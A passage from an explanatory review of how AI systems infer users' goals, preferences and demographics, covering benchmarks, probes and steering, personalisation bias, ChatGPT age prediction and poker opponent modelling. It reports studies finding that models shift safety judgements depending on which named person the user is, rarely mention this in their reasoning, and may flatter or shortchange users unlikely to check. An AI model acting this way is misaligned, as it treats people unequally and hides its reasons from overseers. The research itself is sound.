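| Grid-world questions, correct | 37.7% | 95.0% | 83.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
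| Household questions, correct | 34.8% | 77.8% | 80.2% (AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Grid-world assistance, speed-up | −0.1% | 24.5% | 1.0% (Qwen3-VL-235B) |
| Household assistance, speed-up | 2.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Household assistance with real people, speed-up | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

Each question offered two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The untrained models scored below that. Zhang and colleagues report MindZero's accuracy as a multiple of the untrained models' accuracy, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. AutoToM, which searches for hypotheses and evaluates them when it receives a question, did slightly better than MindZero on the household questions when it used Gemini 3 Flash. With MindZero's small Llama model, AutoToM scored only 51.0% and needed about five times as much computation as MindZero.

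In the assistance tests, a helper acts on its current estimate of the goal while a simulated person works. In the grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash kept changing their guesses about the goal, so the helper kept changing direction and achieved nothing. The comparison was not quite fair, because only MindZero's instructions included the hint that the person would pick up the nearer object first. The simulated person also fitted the method's assumptions well, because it was a Boltzmann-rational planner apart from 15% random actions. The tests were small, with 20 episodes in the grid world and 16 in the household. Training helped some models more than others, and the Llama model that did best on household questions sped up the work by only 4.3%.

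In household assistance, removing the prior reduced the speed-up from 19.1% to 17.0%. The speed-up fell to 10.3% when the model gave only one hypothesis, and to 5.2% without the entropy term. Accounting for uncertainty about the user's goal mattered more here than improving the first guess, because a helper that commits to one goal too early wastes time fetching the wrong things.

In the human study, 12 students at Johns Hopkins University did four household tasks in a simulated apartment. MindZero made them faster on all four, by 8% to 38%, whereas the untrained model slowed them down on two. The difference between MindZero and Gemini 3 Flash was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good. The reported standard errors match the variation across the four tasks, which suggests that the test compared only four pairs of results, and a test that small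 can detect only a large difference.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

All these methods assume that people broadly pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

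Consider a user who always closes the help window. The table gives four explanations that fit perfectly.

| What the user wants | How the user chooses | What an assistant serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| To work undisturbed | Sensibly | Stop offering help |
| To get help | Always takes the worst option | Keep the window open against the user's efforts |
| Nothing at all | Closes help windows regardless | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
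| To do exactly what they already do | Takes whatever is best at that moment | Leave everything as it is |

Watching the user for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the user would do in every situation. Such an observer can predict the user's next action perfectly and still not know how to improve on it. An assistant needs that knowledge whenever it does something for users that they would not have done themselves.

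When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this preference does not help here. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, and the last two in the table contain little else, so no rival can be much shorter. The second explanation in the table is the first with two minus signs added, one on the reward and one on the planner, so the two are about equally long.

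They also argue that the explanation people would accept is longer than these, because it has to identify which choices are mistakes and how large each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last part of the argument is a conjecture open to challenge. If brains work by pursuing goals with certain biases, a program that describes them that way could be the shortest one that generates their behaviour, even if it is complicated. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, because an instruction to pick the lowest value is no longer than one to pick the highest, and a programmer can write preferences as penalties as easily as rewards.

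Beliefs are also hard to infer from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world, which leaves some doubt about what the agent would do in new conditions.

### What could fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which define what counts as a preference or a mistake and cannot come from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. It rules out the possibility that a user always takes the worst option, but it also takes any mistake someone makes regularly as a sign of what they like. A later section covers what happens when such an assumption is wrong.

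In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong describes how a few assumptions might be enough to tell preferences from biases. If people labelled some examples of each, an algorithm might learn the difference and then use psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels to learn the rest. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. He thinks the effect of an irrelevant number on what people will pay is formally very close to a matter of taste, so an algorithm might sort the labelled examples correctly and get everything else wrong.

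Language models make the optimistic scenario more plausible for simple goals. For example, the model that supplied MindZero's priors identified putting an apple in the dishwasher as an implausible goal. Harder cases are less promising because people disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

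An assistant could also ask users what they want. Armstrong argues that an answer is another piece of behaviour, which an algorithm could interpret as a "speech act", like a dishonest politician's promise. To treat the answer as information, the system must assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is modest when an assistant asks whether someone wants a chart, but less safe when it asks about deeper values, where even the order of the questions can change the answers.

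In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Preferences should affect both, while many biases affect one more than the other, so the differences could help reveal the biases. For example, people tend to act more impatiently than they say they want to. The comparison would reduce the number of assumptions needed, but it would miss any bias that affected actions and approval equally. Someone would also have to decide which to trust when the two conflict, as with the learner who says they want to understand the subject but keeps asking for answers.

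Richer data can settle some of the ambiguities. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls. She may want his money and infer from the cards that his hand is weak. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and infer from his confident manner that his hand is strong. Watching her play when she knows his cards would show which explanation is right. It would not rule out the possibility that she always acts against her own wishes, because both explanations assume that she acts sensibly.

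An experimenter can deliberately create situations that reveal more about a person. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that changing the rewards a person faces can make biases that depend on the person's beliefs identifiable, though the method can fail for fixed distortions. A known bias can also help an observer infer preferences. In a simulation in *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent always headed for the larger of two rewards, so its route revealed nothing about the value of the smaller one. A short-sighted agent took the smaller reward whenever it was worth anything. From that choice, the observer could infer that the smaller reward had value, but only if the observer knew the agent was short-sighted.

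De Peuter and Kaski's assistant infers a user's preferences and biases together while giving advice. In their model, the user first chooses an action, then decides whether to switch to the one the assistant suggests. The better the suggestion looks to the user, the more likely they are to switch. A rejection may therefore mean that the user wants something else or that they misunderstand the problem, and their later reactions help distinguish the two. In simulations, this assistant did better than one that ignored biases, which was possible because its designers had specified which biases a user could have. Assistance games and CLIPS, described in the section on helping over many steps, also combine inference about the user with decisions about how to help.

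### When heavy use is a poor guide

Many systems take time spent, clicks or accepted suggestions as a measure of what people value. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this can fail even when an online platform's only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

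In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, such as a video, the impulsive side moves straight on to the next with probability *p*, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides. It goes on getting value from the session with probability *q* after each item, and once its interest is over, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item has an average value *v* while the interest lasts, and takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected length of a session *T* and its expected value to the thoughtful side *S* are

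$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the thoughtful side wanted, and the second covers those the user watched after wanting to stop. Both kinds of item make the session longer, but only the first kind makes it more valuable. The table shows the results for *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Value to the user |
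|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| Even more moreish | 0.909 | 0.8 | 15 | Just above 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would count the second and third rows as equal successes, although one change doubled the user's benefit and the other halved it. If the platform kept making its content more moreish, use would rise steadily until the user's thoughtful side decided that visiting was no longer worthwhile. The user would then quit "cold turkey", shortly after being the platform's most active user.

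Longer use can also be worse for reasons other than impulse. A long series of instructional videos can hold someone's attention for longer than a short one that would have answered their question, yet be worth less to them. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that session length is a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

The model is theoretical and was not fitted to data from a real platform. It also assumes that what the user really wants is what their thoughtful side wants, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Session data alone could not have justified that assumption. Someone who thinks people are often too strict with themselves might give the impulsive side some weight too.

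Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of content a platform has. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, but a platform could use them to check whether changes that increase use also increase satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they want to spend and compare the answer with how long they actually spend. In the third row, users want five items and watch ten. Closing that gap would be a poor goal in itself, though, because a user who never visits has no gap.

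## What language models infer about the people they talk to

The systems in the previous sections were designed to infer things about users, whereas a conversational language model does so as a by-product of learning to predict text. If a training document begins "my chart thingy vanished lol", the rest is likely to be informal, and a helpful reply would avoid technical terms. A document that begins "the pivot chart lost its data source after the refresh" probably comes from an experienced user, and a reply to it would assume more knowledge. A model predicts both continuations better if it tracks signs of the writer's age, education, mood and purpose.

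*Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, found that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about people from their essays alone. Later training, in which people rate a model's answers, adds another incentive to make such inferences. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, point out that a model can earn higher ratings by tailoring its answers to the person reading them.

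Training can also teach a model to make the wrong inference. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigated this with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in sentences. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly identified the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the model replied. The researchers then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. To predict those answers, the model had to guess the user's native language from an English prompt. The tool often gets details wrong, so the training examples are stronger evidence than the descriptions that led to them.

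### How a linear probe works

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, with one list for each word or part of a word at each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact about the user from such a list. To build a probe for university education, researchers collect conversations with users whose education they know. They run the model on each conversation and save the activations *h* from one layer and one position, such as the end of the user's message. They then find weights *w* and a constant *b* that make this formula high for graduates and low for everyone else:

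$$P(\text{graduate} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

The last step is to test the formula on conversations it has not seen. The language model itself stays the same throughout.

In practice *h* contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If *h* = (2, −1), *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, then *w* · *h* + *b* = 1.5, and the probe gives a probability of 0.82 that the user is a graduate. Subtracting *w* from *h* gives (0.5, −1.5), which lowers the probability to 0.27. Researchers can make the same change inside the running model, which is called steering, and see whether it answers as if the user had less education. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so steering is the better test of whether the information affects the answers.

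### The user-model dashboard

*What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports that several openly available chatbots represent a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in a form that linear probes can read. The group's work began in 2024 with a dashboard for Llama-2-Chat-13B that showed the model's estimates of these four attributes during a conversation and let the user change them to steer its answers. People who tried the dashboard liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control, and it helped them notice biased answers.

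The dashboard used two kinds of probe. "Reading" probes used the activations after a prompt that asked the model about the user, and "control" probes, used for steering, used those at the end of the user's message. Both were over 90% accurate. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how much of this accuracy required a language model by training a simple classifier on the frequencies of words and short letter sequences in the same conversations.

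| Attribute | Always guessing the most common value | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Garg's classifier, which used only the wording of the conversations, did about as well as the reading probes and better than the control probes. In these synthetic conversations, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users who had a given attribute, and the role-play made the attribute obvious. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the clues it had learned came from GPT-3.5's writing style rather than the attribute.

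Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the language model has a model of the user, though it may still have one. His comparison does not weaken the steering evidence. If changing the activations changes the answer while the conversation stays the same, the conversation's wording cannot explain the difference.

### What the model assumes and who the user is

A model may mistake a woman for a man, and its answers will then reflect that mistake. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce therefore measure what the model assumes about the user, which they call its revealed belief. They add a question whose answer depends on the user attribute being studied, such as where to renew a driving licence, and have another language model judge what the reply assumes about the user. If the reply names an office in Tokyo, the model has assumed that the user lives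 in Japan.

They then trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that receives activations and answers questions about them in English. Anyone can ask it about an attribute that was not in its training data, without having to train a new probe. In each synthetic training example, an instruction to the model revealed something about the user, such as that she was a mother of two, and the user then asked a question to which this was relevant. The researchers kept only the examples where the model's reply reflected the information.

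Choi and colleagues tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had also completed a survey about themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it predicted the model's assumption more accurately than the user's actual gender. For the 70B version, the decoder was correct 47% of the time, while asking the model gave the correct gender 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the form of the question.

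These results are poor, since always guessing the same gender would be right about half the time if men and women were equally common. The larger model's score of 6% is too low to come from ordinary wrong guesses, which suggests that the model avoids giving a definite answer when asked. Choi and colleagues infer that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

They also tried to change the model's assumption by altering the activations until the decoder's output changed. With a decoder that read only one middle layer, the output soon switched to the new attribute, but the model behaved as before. Reliable control required a decoder that read every layer. A dashboard built on the single-layer version could therefore show users that their correction had worked when it had no effect on the answers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026)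 found that a model does not store its inferences about the user at a fixed position in the text, so a probe that always reads from the same position may miss them.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a method for both reading and changing the user model. They ask a model multiple-choice questions about the user after a real conversation and record the probability it gives each answer. A matrix *A* compresses the activations from the conversation into a list of 128 numbers, *v*. A second copy of the model sees only the question, and a matrix *B* adds the compressed information to its activations:

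$$v = A h, \qquad \tilde h_{\text{question}} = h_{\text{question}} + B v$$

Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. Since the second copy isn't given the conversation, all its information about the user must come through *v*.

Editing *v* changed Llama's answer about the targeted attribute in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for the same kind of edit to the full activations and 13% for a random edit. Part of this advantage comes from the training, which rewarded *B* for changing answers to this kind of question. The edits also affected free-form replies, for example by changing the main character of a story. Altering the intent that the model attributed to the user changed how often it refused requests. But the edits were not very precise, and answers about untargeted attributes changed 37% of the time.

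Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained on prompts that state or strongly hint at an attribute, as in much earlier research. For Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how badly the first set of probes failed, because the correct answer was defined differently for the two kinds of text. It was the attribute in the cue for the artificial prompts, but the model's own answer about the user for natural conversations.

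The average of *v* over all the conversations gives a kind of default user. In all three models Holmov and colleagues tested, this was a middle-income European man with no political leaning and harmless intentions, though the models were confident only about the intentions. But when Choi and colleagues asked one of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. The model's apparent assumption about gender therefore depends on how researchers look for it. Its "belief about the user" may be more like a set of tendencies that different questions bring out than a single stored fact.

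### Conversation, memory and classifiers

A chat product can draw on three separate sources of information about the user.

| Source | Form | How long it lasts | How the user can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Activations produced as the model reads the text | The length of the conversation | By telling the model something different |
| Stored memory | Written notes that the product adds to later conversations | Until someone changes or deletes them | By editing the notes, if the product shows them |
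| Dedicated classifier | A label on the account, such as "under 18" | Until the prediction changes or the user proves otherwise | By an appeal, if the company offers one |

Inferences from the conversation can change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tracked a small Llama model's estimate of the user's age when a different user took over partway through a conversation. The estimate changed at once if the new user announced the switch, and within one or two turns otherwise. Notes saved in memory last longer, and the screen-watching assistants described earlier rely on a similar kind of memory.

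A model can infer much more about a user from a short note than the note states. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied Claude Code, a programming assistant that includes the user's email address in the text the model receives and can keep a file of notes about the user. Given a name and a professional background, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people tested. It was less certain when given only an email address. Deleting details about a well-known person from the notes may therefore achieve little if the name remains.

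Correcting one source does not change the others. A user who deletes every stored note can still reveal their age through the way they write, and proving their age to a classifier does not stop the chat model from inferring a different age.

### How the answers change

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether indirect clues to a user's race, gender or age affect recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a clue, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap", while the other version had neutral details. Both ended with a request for five films.

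The clues significantly changed the recommendations in 31 of the 45 combinations of five models and nine groups. Clues that the user was Black or a child had an effect in every model. Clues that the user was white had no effect in any model, possibly because the models' ordinary recommendations already match what they associate with white users. When a conversation contained clues to two attributes, the change was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate changes.

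Yan and colleagues also compared the activations from each pair of conversations. In the groups with the strongest effects, larger differences in activations went with larger changes in the recommended films, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing this difference while the model wrote its answer often reduced the effect more than telling the model to ignore demographics. That instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the method may work differently in larger ones.

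Recognising an individual had smaller effects on average. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities, including 70 well-known people in AI, and set it tasks unrelated to the user's identity. With the well-known people, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary members of the public, and its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower. It also marked answers slightly more harshly. Unknown people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

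Some individuals made much more difference. When a request was borderline harmful, Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat it as suspicious if it came from Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, and 14 points more likely if it came from the linguist Emily Bender. The study singled out the largest of many effects, which tends to exaggerate their size, but Askell's effect on Claude's confidence was nearly eight standard deviations from the public average, too large to be chance. Her name also lowered stated confidence in 22 of 24 models from several companies, significantly in 16. The people who matter most seem to vary by model, since Askell ranked only 45th in a full test of GLM-5.2.

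The models rarely mention these effects in their written reasoning. Zhong and colleagues found that models mentioned a recognisable user in fewer than 1% of the main trials, although they could read only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning. Older models such as GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in up to 64% of cases, while the newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3% and still changed their behaviour. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

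Neither study measured whether some groups receive less accurate answers or more flattery. Choi and colleagues warn that a model might give worse answers to people who are unlikely to check them, or agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which features of dialect alone led models to suggest less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal sentences in hypothetical cases.

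Adapting to the user is often right. A child who asks for film recommendations should probably get children's films, but the calculation behind those recommendations may closely resemble one that stereotypes users by race. Choi and colleagues suggest asking whether a fully informed user would approve of the adaptation. By that standard, whether an inference is welcome can depend on the answer in which it is used.

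### Tests of unstated preferences

Inferring what a particular person likes is harder than detecting broad demographic clues. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests whether models can use a person's conversation history to infer preferences the person never stated. In December 2025, versions of GPT-5 were right only 40% to 55% of the time. Models did worse when a preference went against the stereotype for that kind of person or had changed over time, and when they had to work out whose preference it was. They apparently relied on what similar people tend to like, which in Bayesian terms means they gave too much weight to the prior and too little to the evidence from the individual.

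*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can uncover hidden preferences by talking to the user, but that success varies greatly with the task. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models follow preferences less well as the history gets longer and the user expresses them more indirectly. Many models also failed to bring up a relevant preference unprompted in free-form answers, the format closest to ordinary use.

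These tests are hard to score because they often have no single right answer, so researchers use another language model as a judge. *APM* (2026) found that such judges reward well-written answers whether or not they suit the user. Its benchmark links users to style preferences arbitrarily, so a model can beat the baseline only by learning the link from the user's past conversations. *PersonaMem-v2* used GPT-5 to judge free-form answers, but its multiple-choice scores, which need no judge, were similarly low.

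A model can infer a preference correctly but apply it in the wrong place. Someone who enjoys jokes in holiday plans probably does not want them in a letter of condolence. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) compares having a model answer straight after reading past conversations with having it first mark the preferences in each conversation "Apply" or "Suppress". The paper attributes the tendency to apply too many preferences to the act of writing an answer. The instructions may also contribute, because the version without a separate decision tells the model to meet the expectations the user showed in earlier conversations, which implies that they are relevant.

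### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses a dedicated classifier to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the classifier may consider the general topics a person discusses, what times of day and how they use the account, and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* adds the user's stated age to these signals. A stated adult age is not decisive, and an account that starts with the adult version can later move to the teenage one.

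If the classifier predicts that the user is under 18, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, risky viral challenges and sexual or romantic role-play, and it shows no advertisements. Android Authority reports that the system also treats users as under 18 when their age is unclear. This default makes sense if exposing a child to adult content is worse than inconveniencing an adult, but it restricts adults whose habits don't clearly indicate their age.

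An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and tells OpenAI only the date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting the account holder's age. The launch announcement said that wrongly classified users would always have a quick way to confirm their age. The help page says adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but that the option may not be available in other situations.

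The help page says that age prediction "is not perfect" and gives no error rate. Even a fairly accurate classifier could misjudge many adults, because most accounts probably belong to adults. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of accounts belong to minors, and that the classifier flags 90% of those and 5% of the adult accounts. Of every 1,000 accounts, it would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people with teenage restrictions would be adults. Treating unclear cases as minors would raise that share.

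Successful appeals could give OpenAI some idea of how often it misclassifies adults as minors, though they would leave out adults who accepted the restrictions or did not want to send a selfie. They would reveal almost nothing about how often it misclassifies minors as adults, since a 15-year-old with adult access has little reason to report it. To measure that, OpenAI would need a sample of users whose real ages it knew from another source. Even then, an account shared by a parent and a child would have no single correct label.

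## How game-playing programs model an opponent

Researchers often have no single right answer to test a user model against. In a game, they can write the opponent's strategy themselves and measure how much a program wins by working it out. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces this research to the game theory of the early 1950s, in which each player predicted the other from the frequencies of past moves. Dialogue systems later used related methods to work out what a speaker intends, and tutoring programs used them to work out what a student has misunderstood.

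### Why poker became the test case

Unlike chess players, who see the whole board, a poker player sees neither the opponent's cards nor the next card in the deck, and luck can hide whether a strategy is working. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) adds that a player who folds (gives up the hand) doesn't have to show any cards, which hides much of the evidence. A match against a person may last only two or three hundred hands. Strong players also change style on purpose, as Bard and Bowling (2007) note in *Particle Filtering for Dynamic Agent Modelling in Simplified Poker*.

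A program can avoid modelling its opponent by playing its part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, this guarantees a minimum average result against anyone, but it does not take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with only a jack, a queen and a king, shows the difference between an equilibrium strategy and a best response, which is the strategy that earns most if the model of the opponent is right. Each player gets one card and can bet or pass. A player who folds loses one dollar. If nobody folds, the higher card wins one dollar, or two if both players bet. At equilibrium, the first player loses about 5.5 cents a hand. Bard and Bowling point out that the first player's equilibrium strategy loses the same amount against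 an opponent who bluffs with a jack half the time and calls a bet with a queen half the time. The best response to that opponent would break even.

### Learning from hands that nobody shows

A poker opponent who bets may have strong cards or a habit of betting with weak ones. Southey and colleagues treat the cards and the opponent's strategy as separate uncertainties. The cards change with every hand and are dealt with known odds, but the strategy carries over between hands, so the program has to learn it.

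They write the strategy as β, which gives the probability of each action for every combination of private cards *d* and public situation *z*. If both players show their cards after the opponent has made *k* decisions, *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, the likelihood of the hand is

$$P(\text{hand} \mid \beta) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{k} \beta(b_i \mid d, z_i)$$

The odds of the deal and the program's own choices drop out because they are the same for every β. If someone folds, the program adds up the likelihoods for all the cards the opponent could have held:

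$$P(\text{hand} \mid \beta) \propto \sum_{d} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \beta(b_i \mid d, z_i)$$

Suppose a program plays Kuhn poker against an opponent who is equally likely to be a bluffer or a cautious player. With a jack, the bluffer bets 70% of the time and the cautious player 10%. Both always bet with a king. The program holds the queen and passes, and the opponent bets. If the program calls and sees a jack, the probability that the opponent is a bluffer rises to 0.875. If it sees a king, the probability stays at 0.5. If it folds, it doesn't see the card and must average over both possibilities. The bluffer would have bet 85% of the time and the cautious player 55%, so the probability rises only to 0.61.

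The program must then turn its posterior into a strategy. Southey and colleagues tested three methods. The Bayesian best response maximises expected winnings over the whole posterior. Another method finds the opponent's most probable strategy and plays the best response to it. Thompson sampling draws one opponent strategy at random from the posterior and responds to that.

These methods can lead to different actions. In the example, calling with the queen is better than folding if the opponent bluffs with more than a third of jacks. If the probability of a bluffer is 0.4, the average bluffing rate is 0.34, so the Bayesian best response is to call. The most probable strategy is the cautious one, to which the best response is to fold. Thompson sampling calls 40% of the time, so it still reveals some of the opponent's cards.

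Southey and colleagues first tested their methods on Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Their prior was very broad and treated each situation separately. At the start of each 200-hand match, the program drew 1,000 strategies from this prior, then updated their probabilities as it played. Against opponents drawn from the same prior, all three methods won more than Vexbot, a leading program that relied on observed frequencies. This was the most favourable test possible, because the prior was exactly right.

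Against an equilibrium player, which the prior described poorly, the three Bayesian programs did only slightly better than Vexbot. Within 20 hands, nearly all the posterior probability still settled on one of the 1,000 strategies, even though that strategy didn't describe the opponent well. As a result, the three programs played almost identically.

Vexbot could wrongly infer that its opponent always had a winning hand and start folding. The opponent then never had to reveal the cards that would have corrected the mistake.

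In full Texas hold'em, a program almost never meets the same situation twice, so it has to generalise. An expert therefore described each strategy with ten numbers, such as how often a player bluffs compared with the ideal rate. With a prior based on these numbers, Thompson sampling did about as well as Vexbot, and slightly better late in the 200 hands.

### Following an opponent who changes

All these calculations assume that the opponent's strategy stays the same. Bard and Bowling drop this assumption by using a particle filter, which represents the posterior as a collection of guesses called particles. In their version of Kuhn poker, each particle has two numbers: how often the opponent calls a bet with a queen and how often they bluff with a jack.

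The filter needs an observation model, which gives the probability of a hand for each possible strategy, and a motion model, which describes how strategies change between hands. Bard and Bowling try a switching model, in which the opponent adopts a random new strategy with probability ρ after each hand, and a drift model, in which both numbers move by small random amounts. If *x* is the strategy and *z* is what the program observes, the update is

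$$P(x_t \mid z_{1:t}) \propto P(z_t \mid x_t) \int P(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\,P(x_{t-1} \mid z_{1:t-1})\,dx_{t-1}$$

The filter approximates this in three steps. It moves each particle according to the motion model, weights it by how well it predicts the new hand, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. Suppose 50 particles represent the bluffer from the earlier example and 50 the cautious player. After the opponent shows a jack, resampling leaves about 88 bluffers and 12 cautious players. With ρ = 0.05, about five of the 100 then jump to random strategies, so some particles will probably be close to the new strategy if the opponent later stops bluffing. Without these jumps, the cautious particles could disappear, and no later evidence would restore them.

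Lumière accounted for changes in the user by giving old evidence less weight over time, at a rate its experts chose. With a motion model, the designer instead specifies how the person might change, which makes the assumption easier to test.

Bard and Bowling first compared their filter with an earlier method by Hoehn and colleagues, which spent the first 50 hands exploring and then estimated the opponent's strategy. The opponents in this test never changed their strategies, and the filter assumed they would not. The table shows expected winnings in dollars over 200 hands.

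| Opponent | Calls with a queen | Bluffs with a jack | Particle filter | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 80% | 29% | 4.3 | −9.0 |
| O2 | 75% | 80% | 18.7 | 9.0 |
| O3 | 67% | 40% | −2.7 | −9.0 |
| O4 | 17% | 20% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| O5 | 25% | 17% | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| O6 | 25% | 67% | 10.6 | 16.0 |

The filter did better against four opponents, slightly worse against O4 and clearly worse against O6. One possible reason for the worse results is that it never gave up money in the current hand to learn more about the opponent. Both methods still beat equilibrium play, which would lose about $11 over 200 hands.

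Bard and Bowling ran 1,000-hand matches against opponents who changed how they played. The filter made money against all nine opponents when it had the right motion model, meaning the right assumption about how the opponent changed. But when it assumed that an opponent with a 5% chance of switching after each hand never changed, it lost almost $22. When the program also estimated the rate of change during play, assuming that a switching opponent drifted, or the reverse, reduced its winnings by at most $9.

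### Choosing among known types

Learning an opponent's strategy from scratch takes many observations. Type-based methods instead start with a short list of complete strategies, called types, and use Bayes' rule to infer which one the opponent is using. The types may come from an expert or from earlier opponents. Albrecht and Stone note that this can work after only a few observations if the list contains the opponent's true type or one close to it.

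The list of types can also fail completely when a user does something that none of the types would do. Suppose an assistant's only types are a user who wants a chart and always opens the Insert menu, and a user who wants to format cells and always opens the Format menu. If the user opens the Review menu, both types have a likelihood of zero, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Søndberg-Jeppesen, Jensen and Zeng (2013), in *Opponent Modeling in a PGM framework*, argue that such surprises are inevitable when players model each other, because a model of the opponent has to contain the opponent's model of the program, and that chain must end in a simplification that is wrong.

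They fix this by adding a type that plays at random. This type gives every possible move some probability, so the update always works. Boltzmann rationality avoids zero probabilities in a similar way, as did the small default probability that Heckerman and Horvitz gave to unexpected words.

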